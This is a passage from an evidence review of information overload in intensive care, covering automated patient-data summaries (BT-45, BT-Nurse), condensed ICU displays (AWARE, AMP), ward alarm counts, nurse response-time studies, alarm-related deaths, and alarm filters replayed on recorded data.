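BT-45 did about as well as the human writers on five of the eight actions and significantly worse on the other three. It did worst when staff needed to adjust the monitoring equipment, because it treated sensor artefacts as unimportant. That makes sense when a baby needs treatment, but here the sensors needed attention. In the example, the human writer mentioned spikes in the skin sensor's readings and several episodes of artefact, while BT-45 mentioned one oxygen spike and no artefacts. Woods and colleagues had warned that removing clutter could cause this problem.

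Reiter's team considered having the program first decide whether staff should attend to the baby or to the sensors, and then write the summary to match. They were unsure whether this was feasible or even desirable. Such a program would be making part of the diagnosis, and if it chose wrongly, it would leave out the facts staff could use to correct the mistake.

Leaving out an artefact could also make the rest of the text confusing. BT-45 reported that the skin sensor's oxygen reading had suddenly decreased to 8.1, and then that it had suddenly decreased to 9.3. Readers objected that this made no sense. The reading had jumped to 19 in between, but the program had correctly identified the jump as an artefact and left it out. One human text contained a similar slip about temperature, but no participant complained, so readers seem to tolerate some gaps better than others.

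In the temperature scenarios, BT-45 described each sensor more or less separately. A baby's core and skin temperatures mean more when staff read them together. One human writer put both in a sentence saying that the baby was warm centrally while the outer temperature drifted down. BT-45 gave the two starting values, then reported the drop in a new paragraph. Across all 24 scenarios, 18 of its paragraphs mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared with 3 in the human texts. It was also poor at detecting changes that took minutes rather than seconds, such as those in temperature.

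When the right decision was to do nothing, staff needed to know that the baby had been stable. BT-45 rarely gave that kind of overview, and was better at listing events than at describing periods when little happened.

BT-45 could also mislead readers about time, because it dated a procedure from the first attempt. If the last attempt to insert the line had succeeded at 14:08, BT-45 would have written that staff inserted the line successfully at 13:53. A reader might then assume that the baby had been able to receive drugs through it for 15 minutes longer than it had.

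Two specialists in discourse analysis, the study of how people structure speech and text, compared some of the summaries. They concluded that the human writers were much better at linking related events into a coherent account. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*, the project's main technical paper, also lists narrative and the reporting of time as weaknesses.

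These explanations are plausible, but the team proposed them after seeing which scenarios had gone badly, and did not test them by fixing one fault at a time. The human and computer texts mentioned quite different sets of events, with an average overlap of 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical. However, the overlap was not significantly related to the gap in scores, so copying the human writers' selection of events might not have closed the gap. Language models write more fluently than BT-45 did, but fluent wording would not correct a wrong time or restore a missing artefact.

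### A summary program on the ward

The BabyTalk team later tried a related program with nurses who were caring for the babies it described. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues report a two-month test at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. BT-Nurse summarised a 12-hour shift in under a minute, using data already in the unit's computer system. It covered the baby's current status and problems, but only two of the ten body systems in a full shift summary, breathing and circulation.

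Over the two months, 54 nurses gave 165 ratings. They agreed that the summary was understandable in 90% of cases, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. In their comments, nurses asked for more content far more often than for less, even when the researchers excluded topics the program was never meant to cover. One nurse wrote that the summary should have given the size of a very small baby's breathing tube. BT-Nurse never reported tube size because it usually doesn't matter, so a fixed rule about importance again failed in an unusual case.

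Another 46 comments concerned incorrect content, mostly because of software bugs. For example, the program sometimes listed problems that staff had already resolved. However, one nurse said the program had picked up a change in heart rate that she had missed.

These ratings are weak evidence about performance. Hunter and colleagues did not measure decisions, and staff in the 2005 experiment had preferred the display that helped them less. The study also had no human summaries for comparison, because the unit's nurses did not write detailed ones.

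Nurses finishing a shift disagreed that the summary was accurate in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.2% for nurses starting one, but the two groups' accuracy ratings did not differ significantly overall. If the gap is real, it is worrying, because incoming nurses rely more on the summary and, having seen less of the shift, are less able to spot mistakes.

### AWARE and the shortened patient record

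Several research groups have tried to improve the electronic records used in adult intensive care. One display, AWARE, groups a patient's most useful data by body system, so that a doctor can see blood pressure and the drugs that affect it in one place. Conventional records usually group data by type, with laboratory results on one screen and medications on another.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the approach in 2011 with 20 intensive care doctors. The researchers told them that a patient was bleeding and asked them to answer clinical questions from the record. Each doctor reviewed four patients with the standard record and four with the new display, in random order. The standard record contained a median of 1,008 data points per patient, compared with 102 in the new display.

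The doctors did better with the new display on every measure. Their median workload score on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was 38.8, compared with 58 for the standard record, and they made a median of 0.5 errors, compared with 2. The median time for the first patient was 93 seconds with the new display and 145 with the standard record. With practice, these medians fell to 54 and 112 seconds by the fourth patient, and the time saved by using the new display grew from 36% to 52%.

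The new display had about 90% fewer data points but cut the time doctors needed by only about a third to a half. If doctors read every item, the saving should have been much larger. They probably skip most items and spend much of their time finding the relevant ones and thinking about them. The number of data points is therefore a poor guide to how long a record takes to use.

The experiment compared only two displays, so it can't show whether 300 items would have worked as well as 102, or whether 50 would have been too few. The task also suited a short list. Doctors can quickly check a bleeding patient's blood count and blood pressure if a display shows them first, but for a patient with a puzzling fever they might need an old laboratory result that the designers left out. Two of the researchers, Ahmed and Vitaly Herasevich, had also helped design the 102-item display. The result may still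 be right, but people who know a display well may find it easy to think of tasks that it handles well.

### AMP and the view of a whole unit

A doctor in intensive care usually looks after several patients and must decide whom to see first. Standard records show one patient at a time, so the doctor may have to open eight or ten charts to decide. Mayo Clinic, a hospital group based in Minnesota, developed the acute care multipatient viewer (AMP) to show a few high-priority details about every patient in a unit on one screen.

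Herasevich, Pinevich and colleagues (2023) followed the approach of the 2011 experiment in *Evaluation of Digital Health Strategy to Support Clinician-Led Critically Ill Patient Population*. They also worked at Mayo Clinic, so the display's own institution was again testing it. Twenty doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part in pairs. Both members of a pair reviewed the same real patients at the same time in separate offices, one using the standard record alone and the other using it with AMP. They then swapped displays and reviewed different patients.

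Each person had to find the patients with failing organs in a unit of 7 to 10 beds, using signs such as a ventilator, continuous dialysis, drugs to raise blood pressure or a high blood lactate level. They also answered questions about four individual patients, such as whether each was ready to try breathing without the ventilator.

AMP shortened the review of the whole unit by 6.1 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.9). The reported ratio implies a fall from about nine minutes to three. For the four individual patients, participants took about 0.7 minutes longer with AMP, although the confidence interval ran from slightly faster to 1.5 minutes slower. All of the time saved therefore came from scanning the unit, so a doctor who already knows which patient to see might gain nothing from AMP.

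Participants also rated their workload 22.6 points lower with AMP, a slightly larger gap than in the 2011 experiment. They knew which display was new, which could have affected their ratings more than their times. Only 12% of invited clinicians took part, and Herasevich and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may have been unusually interested in digital tools. Half rated AMP's usability as excellent, but even in this group a quarter rated it as poor or awful.

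The study's 20 participants were too few to show whether AMP reduced or increased errors. The odds of making more errors were 32% lower with AMP, but the confidence interval ran from 64% lower to 30% higher. The paper's abstract gives the p-value for this result as 0.078, while its results table gives 0.280. Neither is statistically significant. The abstract probably contains a copying error, because 0.280 fits the confidence interval better and 0.078 is also the p-value for individual patients' review times.

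Participants worked in quiet offices, away from patients and interruptions, and used simplified criteria that the researchers supplied. On a real unit, the time saved might be larger because interrupted doctors have to find their place again, or smaller because doctors already know most of their patients. Herasevich and colleagues note that the sickest patients don't always need attention first. In this task, a stable patient on a ventilator would count as a correct answer, even though a patient who had just started to bleed might need a doctor sooner.

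### Separating selection from layout

The experiments differ in what they changed, and most changed several things together:

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Human text and graphs (Law and colleagues) | Selection of facts; words or lines | Patient, list of actions |
| BT-45 text and graphs (van der Meulen and colleagues) | Selection of facts; words or lines | Patient, list of actions, time limit |
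| AWARE and standard record (Ahmed and colleagues) | Amount of data; selection; layout | Type of task |
| AMP plus record and record alone (Herasevich and colleagues) | Selection; layout; view of many patients at once | Questions, access to the full record |

Law's participants chose better actions from text, perhaps because the words themselves helped or because the experts had left out distracting details. BT-45 also used words and left things out, but its readers did no better than those who saw graphs. Text alone is therefore not enough, and the human summaries' advantage must have come at least partly from what the writers selected and how they connected it.

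The 2011 experiment varied the amount of data most clearly, but it also changed the layout. To separate the two effects, researchers could give doctors either all 1,008 data points or only the 102 selected ones, with each set shown in the standard layout or grouped by body system. None of these experiments tested all four combinations. If most of the benefit came from the shorter list, hospitals could cut down their existing screens. If it came from the grouping, they could keep all the data and rearrange it, which would be safer because nothing would be removed.

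*Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records*, a protocol by Khairat and colleagues at the University of North Carolina, describes a larger trial of AWARE. The team built four test patients in AWARE with the same data points as in each hospital's own record, so any difference in performance should depend mainly on how the displays arrange the data and how familiar they are to the staff. The protocol cites work suggesting that visual displays can reduce overload, including a 2020 study by Pollack and Pratt on record visualisations and the mental load of physicians deciding which hospital patients to prioritise.

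The trial took place at four American medical centres and finished in May 2025 with 113 participants, against a target of 120. The registry posted results on 5 May 2026, but the updated copy of the entry (Syfrah, 2023) lists only the protocol as a publication. So far, the trial is mainly useful for its design.

Participants are intensive care doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each reviews one standard and one complex case in their usual record and one of each in AWARE, in random order. AWARE shows seven body systems as separate boxes, which turn yellow when a value is out of range and red when it is far out of range. Opening the box for breathing, for example, shows trends in the relevant vital signs and laboratory results, with medication times underneath. Participants answer four questions about each patient, some of which need a single number while others require combining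 several pieces of information.

The main outcomes are time per question and per patient, accuracy of answers, mouse clicks, usability ratings and signs of fatigue. Workload and eye movements are secondary outcomes. Including complex patients is a good choice, because a layout that helps with an easy case may not help with someone on a ventilator and a dozen drugs. But the comparison may be biased against AWARE, since participants use their own record system at work and see only a brief demonstration of the new display.

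Fatigue will be the hardest outcome to interpret. An eye tracker records pupil size, and the researchers count an instance of fatigue whenever it drops more than 1.5 standard deviations below the person's average for that display. If pupil size is normally distributed, about 7% of readings will fall below the cutoff with either display, however tired the person is. A display that lets people finish sooner would then tend to produce fewer instances because the recording is shorter, and a display that made people steadily more tired might not produce more of them.

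The trial also has links to AWARE's developers, as Mayo Clinic is one of the collaborators listed in BiotechHunter's *Improving Providers' Decision-Making and Reducing Information Overload Using Information Visualization in EHRs*. A university elsewhere leads it, which makes it more independent than the 2011 experiment. But the nurse who demonstrates AWARE to participants also scores their answers, so she knows which display each person used. A doctor reviews the unusual answers, but the nurse's judgement could still affect the accuracy scores, though not the number of mouse clicks.

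## Alarm counts, staff responses and incident reports from real wards

Clinicians on a ward hear alarms for a whole shift while they wash patients, prepare drugs and talk to relatives, whereas those in laboratory experiments had one task and a few quiet minutes to do it. Researchers who study real wards mostly count the alarms, film or time the responses, interview staff, or read incident reports. These methods capture ordinary practice, but they make it hard to separate the effect of alarms from everything else that happens on a busy day.

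### A month of alarms in San Francisco

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm from the patient monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would have heard one from them roughly every four minutes.

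The researchers checked only a small share of these alarms for accuracy. Four nurse scientists with doctoral training reviewed all 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms. They could see seven electrical views of the heart, compared with two on the bedside screen, and could also check blood pressure and oxygen traces. When pairs of reviewers rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

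The reviewers judged 88.8% of the alarms they checked to be false. They checked only about 3% of the alarms that made a sound, so the rate among all the alarms nurses heard may differ. One patient supplied 5,725 of the reviewed alarms, because the heart's electrical signal was weak in most of the views and the monitor missed many beats. The false alarm rate was high even without that patient. Even if all 5,725 of those alarms were false, about 80% of the reviewed alarms from everyone else must have been false too.

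False alarms made up 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation (in which the heart quivers instead of pumping), 67% of those for a stopped heart, and 97% of those for a slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. A nurse who had learned to expect rhythm alarms to be false would have been wrong for about two-thirds of the ventricular fibrillation alarms.

Many true alarms needed no treatment. The reviewers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart, but 334 of these came from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. Under guidelines, shorter episodes do not need drug treatment. The monitors had raised 3,861 alarms for this rhythm, so staff had to pick out one such emergency from about every 320 alarms.

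Some alarms continued because nobody changed a setting. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the irregular-rhythm alarm to a silent message. These alarms were true, so a more accurate detector would not have stopped them.

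The San Francisco team did not watch the staff, so it could not tell from its count how the alarms affected their work. The reviewers also looked only at alarms the monitors had raised, so they could not count emergencies the monitors had missed.

Recent counts are also high. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, observers heard 723 alarms during 43 half-hour sessions in two intensive care units, about one every two minutes. In Nairobi, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms from the oxygen and pulse sensors of 49 premature babies. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, and the researchers infer that many needed no action. But they did not record how staff responded, and a short alarm can still matter. The total is also uncertain, because the paper lists only 98,047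 oxygen alarms and 18,218 pulse alarms, together about a fifth of that number. The larger figure may count some episodes several times.

In Nairobi too, an alarm limit explains part of the burden. More than half of the oxygen alarms were for readings above 96%. The study protocol recommended turning off this upper limit for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen, but staff did not always do so, which meant that healthy readings in these babies could set off alarms.

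*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that earlier studies found 72% to 99% of monitor alarms to be non-actionable or clinically irrelevant. Part of that spread probably comes from the differing definitions of "actionable" described earlier.

### Filming nurses' responses

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, put cameras in patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to find out whether useless alarms slow staff down. They filmed 210 hours of care given by 36 nurses to 40 children. Half of the sessions took place in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras covered the monitor, the child, and every door and window through which staff could look in. When the researchers had alarm data in advance, they first approached nurses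 whose patients had the most alarms.

Research assistants classified each alarm, and a physician checked their work. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have but staff missed or misread it. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, the researchers then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child over the previous two hours. The table gives the typical response time from a statistical model, with its 95% confidence interval, next to the observed median. All times are in minutes.

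| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, model | Intensive care, observed | Ward, model | Ward, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) | 1.6 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) | 9.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) | 6.3 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) | 11.6 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) | 16.0 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) | 8.3 |

According to the model, nurses took about three times as long to respond to an alarm in intensive care, and twice as long on the ward, after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. In the observed ward data, nurses answered half of the alarms that followed 80 or more non-actionable ones within 8.3 minutes, which was faster than after fewer than 30, but a quarter took more than 57 minutes. The slowdown on the ward therefore came from a minority of very long delays. Only 58 ward alarms followed 80 or more non-actionable ones, and they probably came from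 very few children.

The researchers chose the cut-offs of 30 and 80 alarms to separate the half of patients with the fewest alarms from those with high and extreme alarm rates, so neither number is a measured threshold for overload. The difference between the high and extreme groups was not statistically significant in either setting.

The study was also too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. Suppose a toddler keeps kicking off his oxygen sensor and the nurse has already looked in four times this hour. When the alarm sounds again, she finishes giving another child his medicine before she checks. On film, this looks like alarm fatigue, because a slow response followed many useless alarms, but she may have made a sensible choice. Most alarms in the study also texted nurses only the room number and the word "monitor", so they could not tell a loose sensor from a falling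 heart rate without going to look.

### A larger study with a different result

The same team then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on a medical unit for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. With more data, the researchers could allow for several factors at once. In this analysis, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, but several other things did:

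| Factor | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | 1.2 minutes for a lethal heart rhythm | 10.4 for other conditions |
| Nurse's assignment | 3.5 with one patient | 10.6 with more than two |
| Nurse's experience | 4.4 with less than a year | 8.8 with a year or more |
| Child's earlier alarms | 5.5 if any had needed intervention | 10.7 if none had |
| Family in the room | 6.3 if absent | 11.7 if present |
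| Complex care service | 5.3 if the child was on it | 11.1 if not |

Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the nurse's shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If that rate held for 12 hours, a nurse would take between four and five times as long to respond in the last hour as in the first.

Workload accounts for some of this pattern. A nurse with three patients may be busy with one when another's alarm sounds, or may have to choose between two patients whose alarms sound at once. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes this situation as a normal part of the job. The effect of the shift could come from tiredness, tasks that pile up during the day, or growing familiarity with each child.

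The result for experience is harder to interpret. The more experienced Philadelphia nurses may have responded more slowly because, like those in the Chinese interviews described earlier, they had learned which alarms could wait. They may also have become desensitised, and the researchers suggest that long-term exposure could matter more than exposure in the previous two hours. Nurses gain experience and hear useless alarms over the same years, so filming a nurse for one session cannot separate the two effects.

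There is good evidence that nurses prioritize alarms. They answered alarms for lethal rhythms within about a minute. They responded faster to children whose earlier alarms had been serious and more slowly when relatives were present, possibly because a parent can call for help. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average and concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important.

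That conclusion rests on at most 50 alarms, and the way researchers label alarms could exaggerate it. If a child's oxygen level falls and the nurse arrives within a minute, she gives oxygen and the alarm counts as actionable. If she arrives after ten minutes, the level may have recovered by itself, and a reviewer may call the same alarm non-actionable. Quick responses would then make alarms more likely to be labelled actionable. The 2015 definition reduces this problem by including alarms that should have led to action, but reviewers still have to judge that from video.

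The larger study makes it less likely that a burst of useless alarms slows the next response by much. But a two-hour count measures only part of alarm fatigue. A nurse who has come to distrust a ward's alarms over several years might respond slowly even when few have sounded in the past two hours.

### Response times in Swedish emergency departments

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed two months of central alarm records from three Swedish hospitals. The records held 396,011 alarms, of which 85% were technical, such as loose-sensor warnings. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe alarms about a patient's condition. A quarter of these less severe alarms took almost 15 minutes or longer.

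The Swedish staff took longer to confirm alarms when more sounded per hour. Based on the published estimates, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median confirmation time for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the less severe ones. Like the nurses in Philadelphia, they seem to have kept up with the most urgent alarms and let the others wait.

The much shorter Swedish response times are not directly comparable with the American ones, because the Philadelphia researchers timed only alarms in rooms without a clinician, while the Swedish records include alarms that sounded with somebody standing next to the monitor. In the neonatal unit filmed for *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a nurse was already in the room for 35% of critical alarms. Pressing a button also doesn't prove that anyone assessed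 the patient. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false or how many each nurse had heard.

Their interviews with 20 staff point to another cause of delay. Nobody had the job of watching the central screens, and almost everyone thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said that when the nurse was away, the assistant nurse and the doctor might not react because each thought the alarm was somebody else's problem. Better filtering would not solve this, because staff can leave even true alarms to a colleague.

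### Wearable monitors on hospital wards

On general wards, nurses usually measure vital signs every four to six hours. Wearable sensors can measure them continuously, which brings the alarms of intensive care to places with fewer staff. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies of such devices from 19 countries. Of the 48 that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. (The review's own list of studies gives 29, 14 and 3, a small discrepancy that does not change the picture.)

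The negative studies reported interruptions, false alerts and extra mental effort. In some, staff ignored alerts, and in others they switched off or avoided alarms because earlier experience had shown the load was unsustainable.

These numbers don't mean that a new wearable system has a 30 in 48 chance of causing trouble. Shaw and colleagues were mapping the research and did not assess the quality of the studies. Only seven were randomised trials, and 21 were pilots. The count gives equal weight to a Dutch pilot with 20 patients, which the reviewers rated negative on alerts, and an American study of almost 12,000 hospital stays, which they rated positive. Several research teams also appear more than once, so the 48 studies are not all independent.

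A wearable monitor can help nurses notice a sick patient and still burden them with messages about other patients. Of 39 studies that looked at whether wearables helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, 33 were positive and none was negative. The review lists 29 studies with negative findings on alerts, and 16 of them also reported earlier recognition.

The effect on total workload was better than the alert findings might suggest. Of 36 studies of workflow, 22 reported benefits, 11 reported mixed effects and 3 reported mostly negative effects. Nurses tended to save time when the device replaced manual measurements and sent readings straight to the record, but they lost time when they still had to take manual measurements or look after batteries and connections.

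In the studies with positive findings on alerts, staff had usually adjusted the alarm limits, required an abnormal reading to persist, or averaged readings over time. Shaw and colleagues conclude that such adjustments largely determine whether alerts are useful. This is reasonable, but hospitals that put effort into alarm settings may also have better staffing or training, and comparing different studies cannot rule out that these explain the findings.

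### What staff say

*Exploring ICU nurses’ response to alarm management and strategies for alleviating alarm fatigue* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 interview studies covering 249 nurses, most of them in intensive care. Nurses described falling behind with their work, losing trust in alarms and still hearing them at home. One said she tried not to pay attention to alarms so they would not bother her.

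The most worrying account came from a nurse whose patient had set off false low-oxygen alarms for several days. When the alarm sounded again, she assumed it was false, finished her task and sent off a blood sample before going to the patient, who had turned blue. Her decision would have looked sensible to anyone who reviewed the earlier alarms. Laboratory studies describe the same response to unreliable alarms, which usually saves time but delays help when an alarm is real.

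Xu and colleagues cannot estimate how common such events are because they included only studies of nurses who had experienced alarm fatigue.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 nurses in one unit in Hangzhou, China, for *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*. The nurses said alarms interrupted them so often that they could not finish a procedure or a few lines of notes. They also felt that the monitor put their own performance on display. One recalled doctors standing beside her, staring at the screen and urging her to adjust a drug. She said she was afraid of being blamed.

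If that fear is common, response time becomes harder to interpret. A nurse might leave a more useful task unfinished to hurry to an alarm she believes is harmless, because colleagues are watching the same number, and her recorded response time would look excellent. The nurses in Hangzhou asked for clearer levels of urgency, fewer alarms that need no action, and trend displays, so that they would not have to base decisions on a single moment. They also wanted a quieter mode after a failed resuscitation, when minor alarms can continue. These suggestions came from 15 people whom the researchers invited directly, and those who accepted may have been more willing than others to talk about distress.

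Messages in electronic records can cause similar problems. Singh and colleagues (2013), in *Information Overload and Missed Test Results in Electronic Health Record–Based Settings*, surveyed 2,590 primary care practitioners in the US veterans' health system. About 70% said they received more notifications than they could manage, and about 30% said they had missed test results in a way that delayed a patient's care. The survey is old, and both figures are self-reported. Doctors who had missed a result might be more inclined to blame the number of messages, which could partly explain the link between the two.

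More recently, nurses have complained about the software that is supposed to help them. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) draws on focus groups with nurses and was written for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy organisation critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose shift combines several real people's experiences. While she is checking one patient, a "virtual nurse" alert sends her to another who is at risk of falling. Later she looks for errors in AI-written summaries and orders. By the end of the night, she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

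Wells and Park argue that hospitals are introducing these tools hastily, often without saying who is responsible when one makes a mistake. Their account usefully shows how an intelligence layer can add work, since somebody has to answer its alerts and check its output. But Susan is a composite who faces the troubles of many shifts in one, so her story can't establish how often nurses face such interruptions or whether the tools saved time on other tasks. The institute's wider aim is to challenge the power of AI companies, so it is also likely to choose examples that support its case.

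### What self-reported fatigue can show

Nurses are the best source on whether alarms exhaust them, why they silenced one, and whether they still hear alarms in bed. This information matters even if no patient is harmed, because exhausted nurses may leave. Reports from many nurses can also point researchers to problems nobody had thought to measure, such as the fear of blame reported in Hangzhou.

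Self-reports are much weaker evidence about speed or accuracy. People rarely know how long they took to answer an alarm, and they cannot report alarms they never noticed. In the filmed neonatal unit, many nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room, while the cameras in Philadelphia recorded slower responses when family was present. Both could be true, since the hospitals and the children differed, but a researcher with only the nurses' statements could not have tested them.

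Questionnaires also leave the direction of cause unclear. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues' *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), for example, is a cross-sectional survey, in which participants answer only once. If nurses with high alarm fatigue scores also reported sleeping badly, alarms might be disturbing their sleep, poor sleep might be making the alarms harder to bear, or short staffing might be causing both. Researchers could learn more by giving the same nurses a questionnaire before and after a change in alarm settings and comparing their scores with logged response times.

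### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010, a patient died at a prestigious American medical centre while connected to a monitor, and the case brought alarm fatigue to public attention. Drew and colleagues report that the patient's heart rate fell and the monitor raised several low heart rate alarms before the patient had a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that investigated, took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which it concluded had contributed to the death.

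The monitor detected the slow heart rate and raised alarms before the arrest, so a more sensitive detector would have made no difference. The failure was in how the alarms reached staff or how staff responded to them.

The cause there is less certain, because staff may fail to recall an alarm for several reasons. The sound may not have reached them, they may have dismissed it as another false alarm, or they may have judged it unimportant for that patient and later forgotten it. Alarm fatigue fits the second explanation best. Fewer false alarms might have helped in that case, but if the sound had not carried, the unit would have needed louder alarms or a message to a nurse's phone. An investigator would need the alarm times, volume settings and staff positions to tell these explanations apart.

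Finally, an alarm before a death does not prove that a prompt response would have saved the patient. A slow heart rate before an arrest can have a treatable cause, but it can also be part of dying. In the San Francisco study, the ventricular tachycardia alarms that lasted 30 seconds or more came from six patients. Five of those patients died, including three who had asked not to be resuscitated or had a do-not-resuscitate order.

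The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, collects reports of serious incidents. In a 2013 alert, it counted 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Bonafide and colleagues note that it named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. The commission made alarm safety one of its national goals for 2014. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper about an alarm fatigue questionnaire, gives a larger figure of 566 deaths from the databases of the Joint Commission and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

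That paper attributes all 566 deaths to alarm fatigue, which goes too far because "alarm-related" covers many kinds of failure. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* lists faulty equipment, confusing controls, lack of knowledge and too few staff among the causes of alarm-related errors, alongside desensitisation. If a monitor breaks and stays silent, the death that follows is alarm-related but not caused by alarm fatigue.

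These reports also can't provide a rate of alarm-related deaths, because hospitals report only some of them. The Joint Commission's 80 deaths would represent 800 if hospitals reported one in ten, or 8,000 if they reported one in a hundred. After a well-publicized case, investigators are also more likely to ask about alarms and hospitals are more likely to mention them, so the number of reports could rise even as wards became safer.

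A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of monitored patients or of alarms that staff did not answer. Incident reports leave out unanswered alarms that did no harm, which are probably far more common than those that did, and patients who survived because a nurse responded to an alarm. To estimate how dangerous an ignored alarm is, a hospital would have to log every alarm and response, then follow all the patients whose alarms went unanswered, including the great majority who went home.

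## Filters tested on recorded patient data

Researchers can test an alarm filter without risk to patients by running it on signals a hospital has already recorded. They know what later happened to each patient, so they can count how many alarms the filter would have removed and check whether any of those came before a complication. They can't tell how staff would have worked with fewer alarms, because the staff at the time were responding to the unfiltered alarms.

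### How a replay works

For *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* (2021), van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues in Amsterdam tested several alarm rules on recorded data from 39 surgical patients. Each patient had worn a chest patch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes. The researchers first rebuilt the monitor's own alarm rule, and their copy reproduced 96% of the alarms that had actually sounded and added two that had not. They then changed one part of the rule at a time and ran each version on the same 3,999 hours of data.

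The versions were scored against the 18 complications that patients' records showed during monitoring, including pneumonia and leaks after bowel surgery. An alarm counted as an early warning if it sounded in the 24 hours before staff confirmed a complication that could explain it. The original rule raised 83 alarms, about one per patient every two days, and gave early warning of 7 of the 18 complications.

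This scoring favours rules that raise many alarms. A rule that averages two alarms a day will often raise one in a 24-hour window by chance, so some of its apparent early warnings may be coincidences.

Other replays start from a collection of alarms instead of a list of complications. *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* used 9,290 alarms from about 1,246 hours of intensive care. Its two main measures were sensitivity and the share of false alarms that a filter removed. Labelling the alarms took some judgement, because some were not clinically relevant but still helped staff.

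A collection of alarms can't be used to calculate the monitor's specificity, because it doesn't include the uneventful moments when the monitor correctly stayed silent. It also leaves out emergencies that the monitor missed, so a filter with 100% sensitivity on such data has kept every genuine alarm but may not have caught every emergency.

### Removing artefacts

*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) explains that artefacts in a heart trace can closely resemble dangerous rhythms. Software therefore has to look for signs of noise in the trace itself. In *Reducing False Alarm Rates and Workload in ICUs* (2025), Oh, Kim and colleagues describe a filter that measures the spread of voltage along the baseline and the length of the line each heartbeat traces. A jagged, noisy beat traces a much longer line than a clean one. If the filter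 finds noise in a beat, or twice in a row in the baseline, the monitor stops analysing that stretch and displays a "noise signal" message.

Artefact removal made only a modest difference in the Copenhagen home-monitoring study. When Sigvardt and colleagues replayed 8,372 hours of data from their 98 patients, removing artefacts alone lowered the median number of alerts per patient per day from 74 to 67.

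Some kinds of alert became more common after cleaning. Alerts for oxygen saturation at or below 88% rose from an average of 7.8 per patient per day to 9.1. Sigvardt and colleagues suggest that a better signal may explain the rise, but the counting rules may also have contributed to it. They describe repeat alerts every ten minutes for the cleaned data but not for the raw data, so one long episode may have counted once before cleaning and several times after it. If so, the fall from 74 to 67 understates how much artefact removal helped.

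### Waiting before sounding an alarm

Many abnormal readings return to normal within seconds, so a monitor can avoid alarms by waiting. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates what a 10-second delay would have done on one unit, and compares it with slightly looser limits:

| Alarm | Looser limit | Reduction from looser limit | Reduction from 10-second delay | Reduction from both |
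|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen saturation | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
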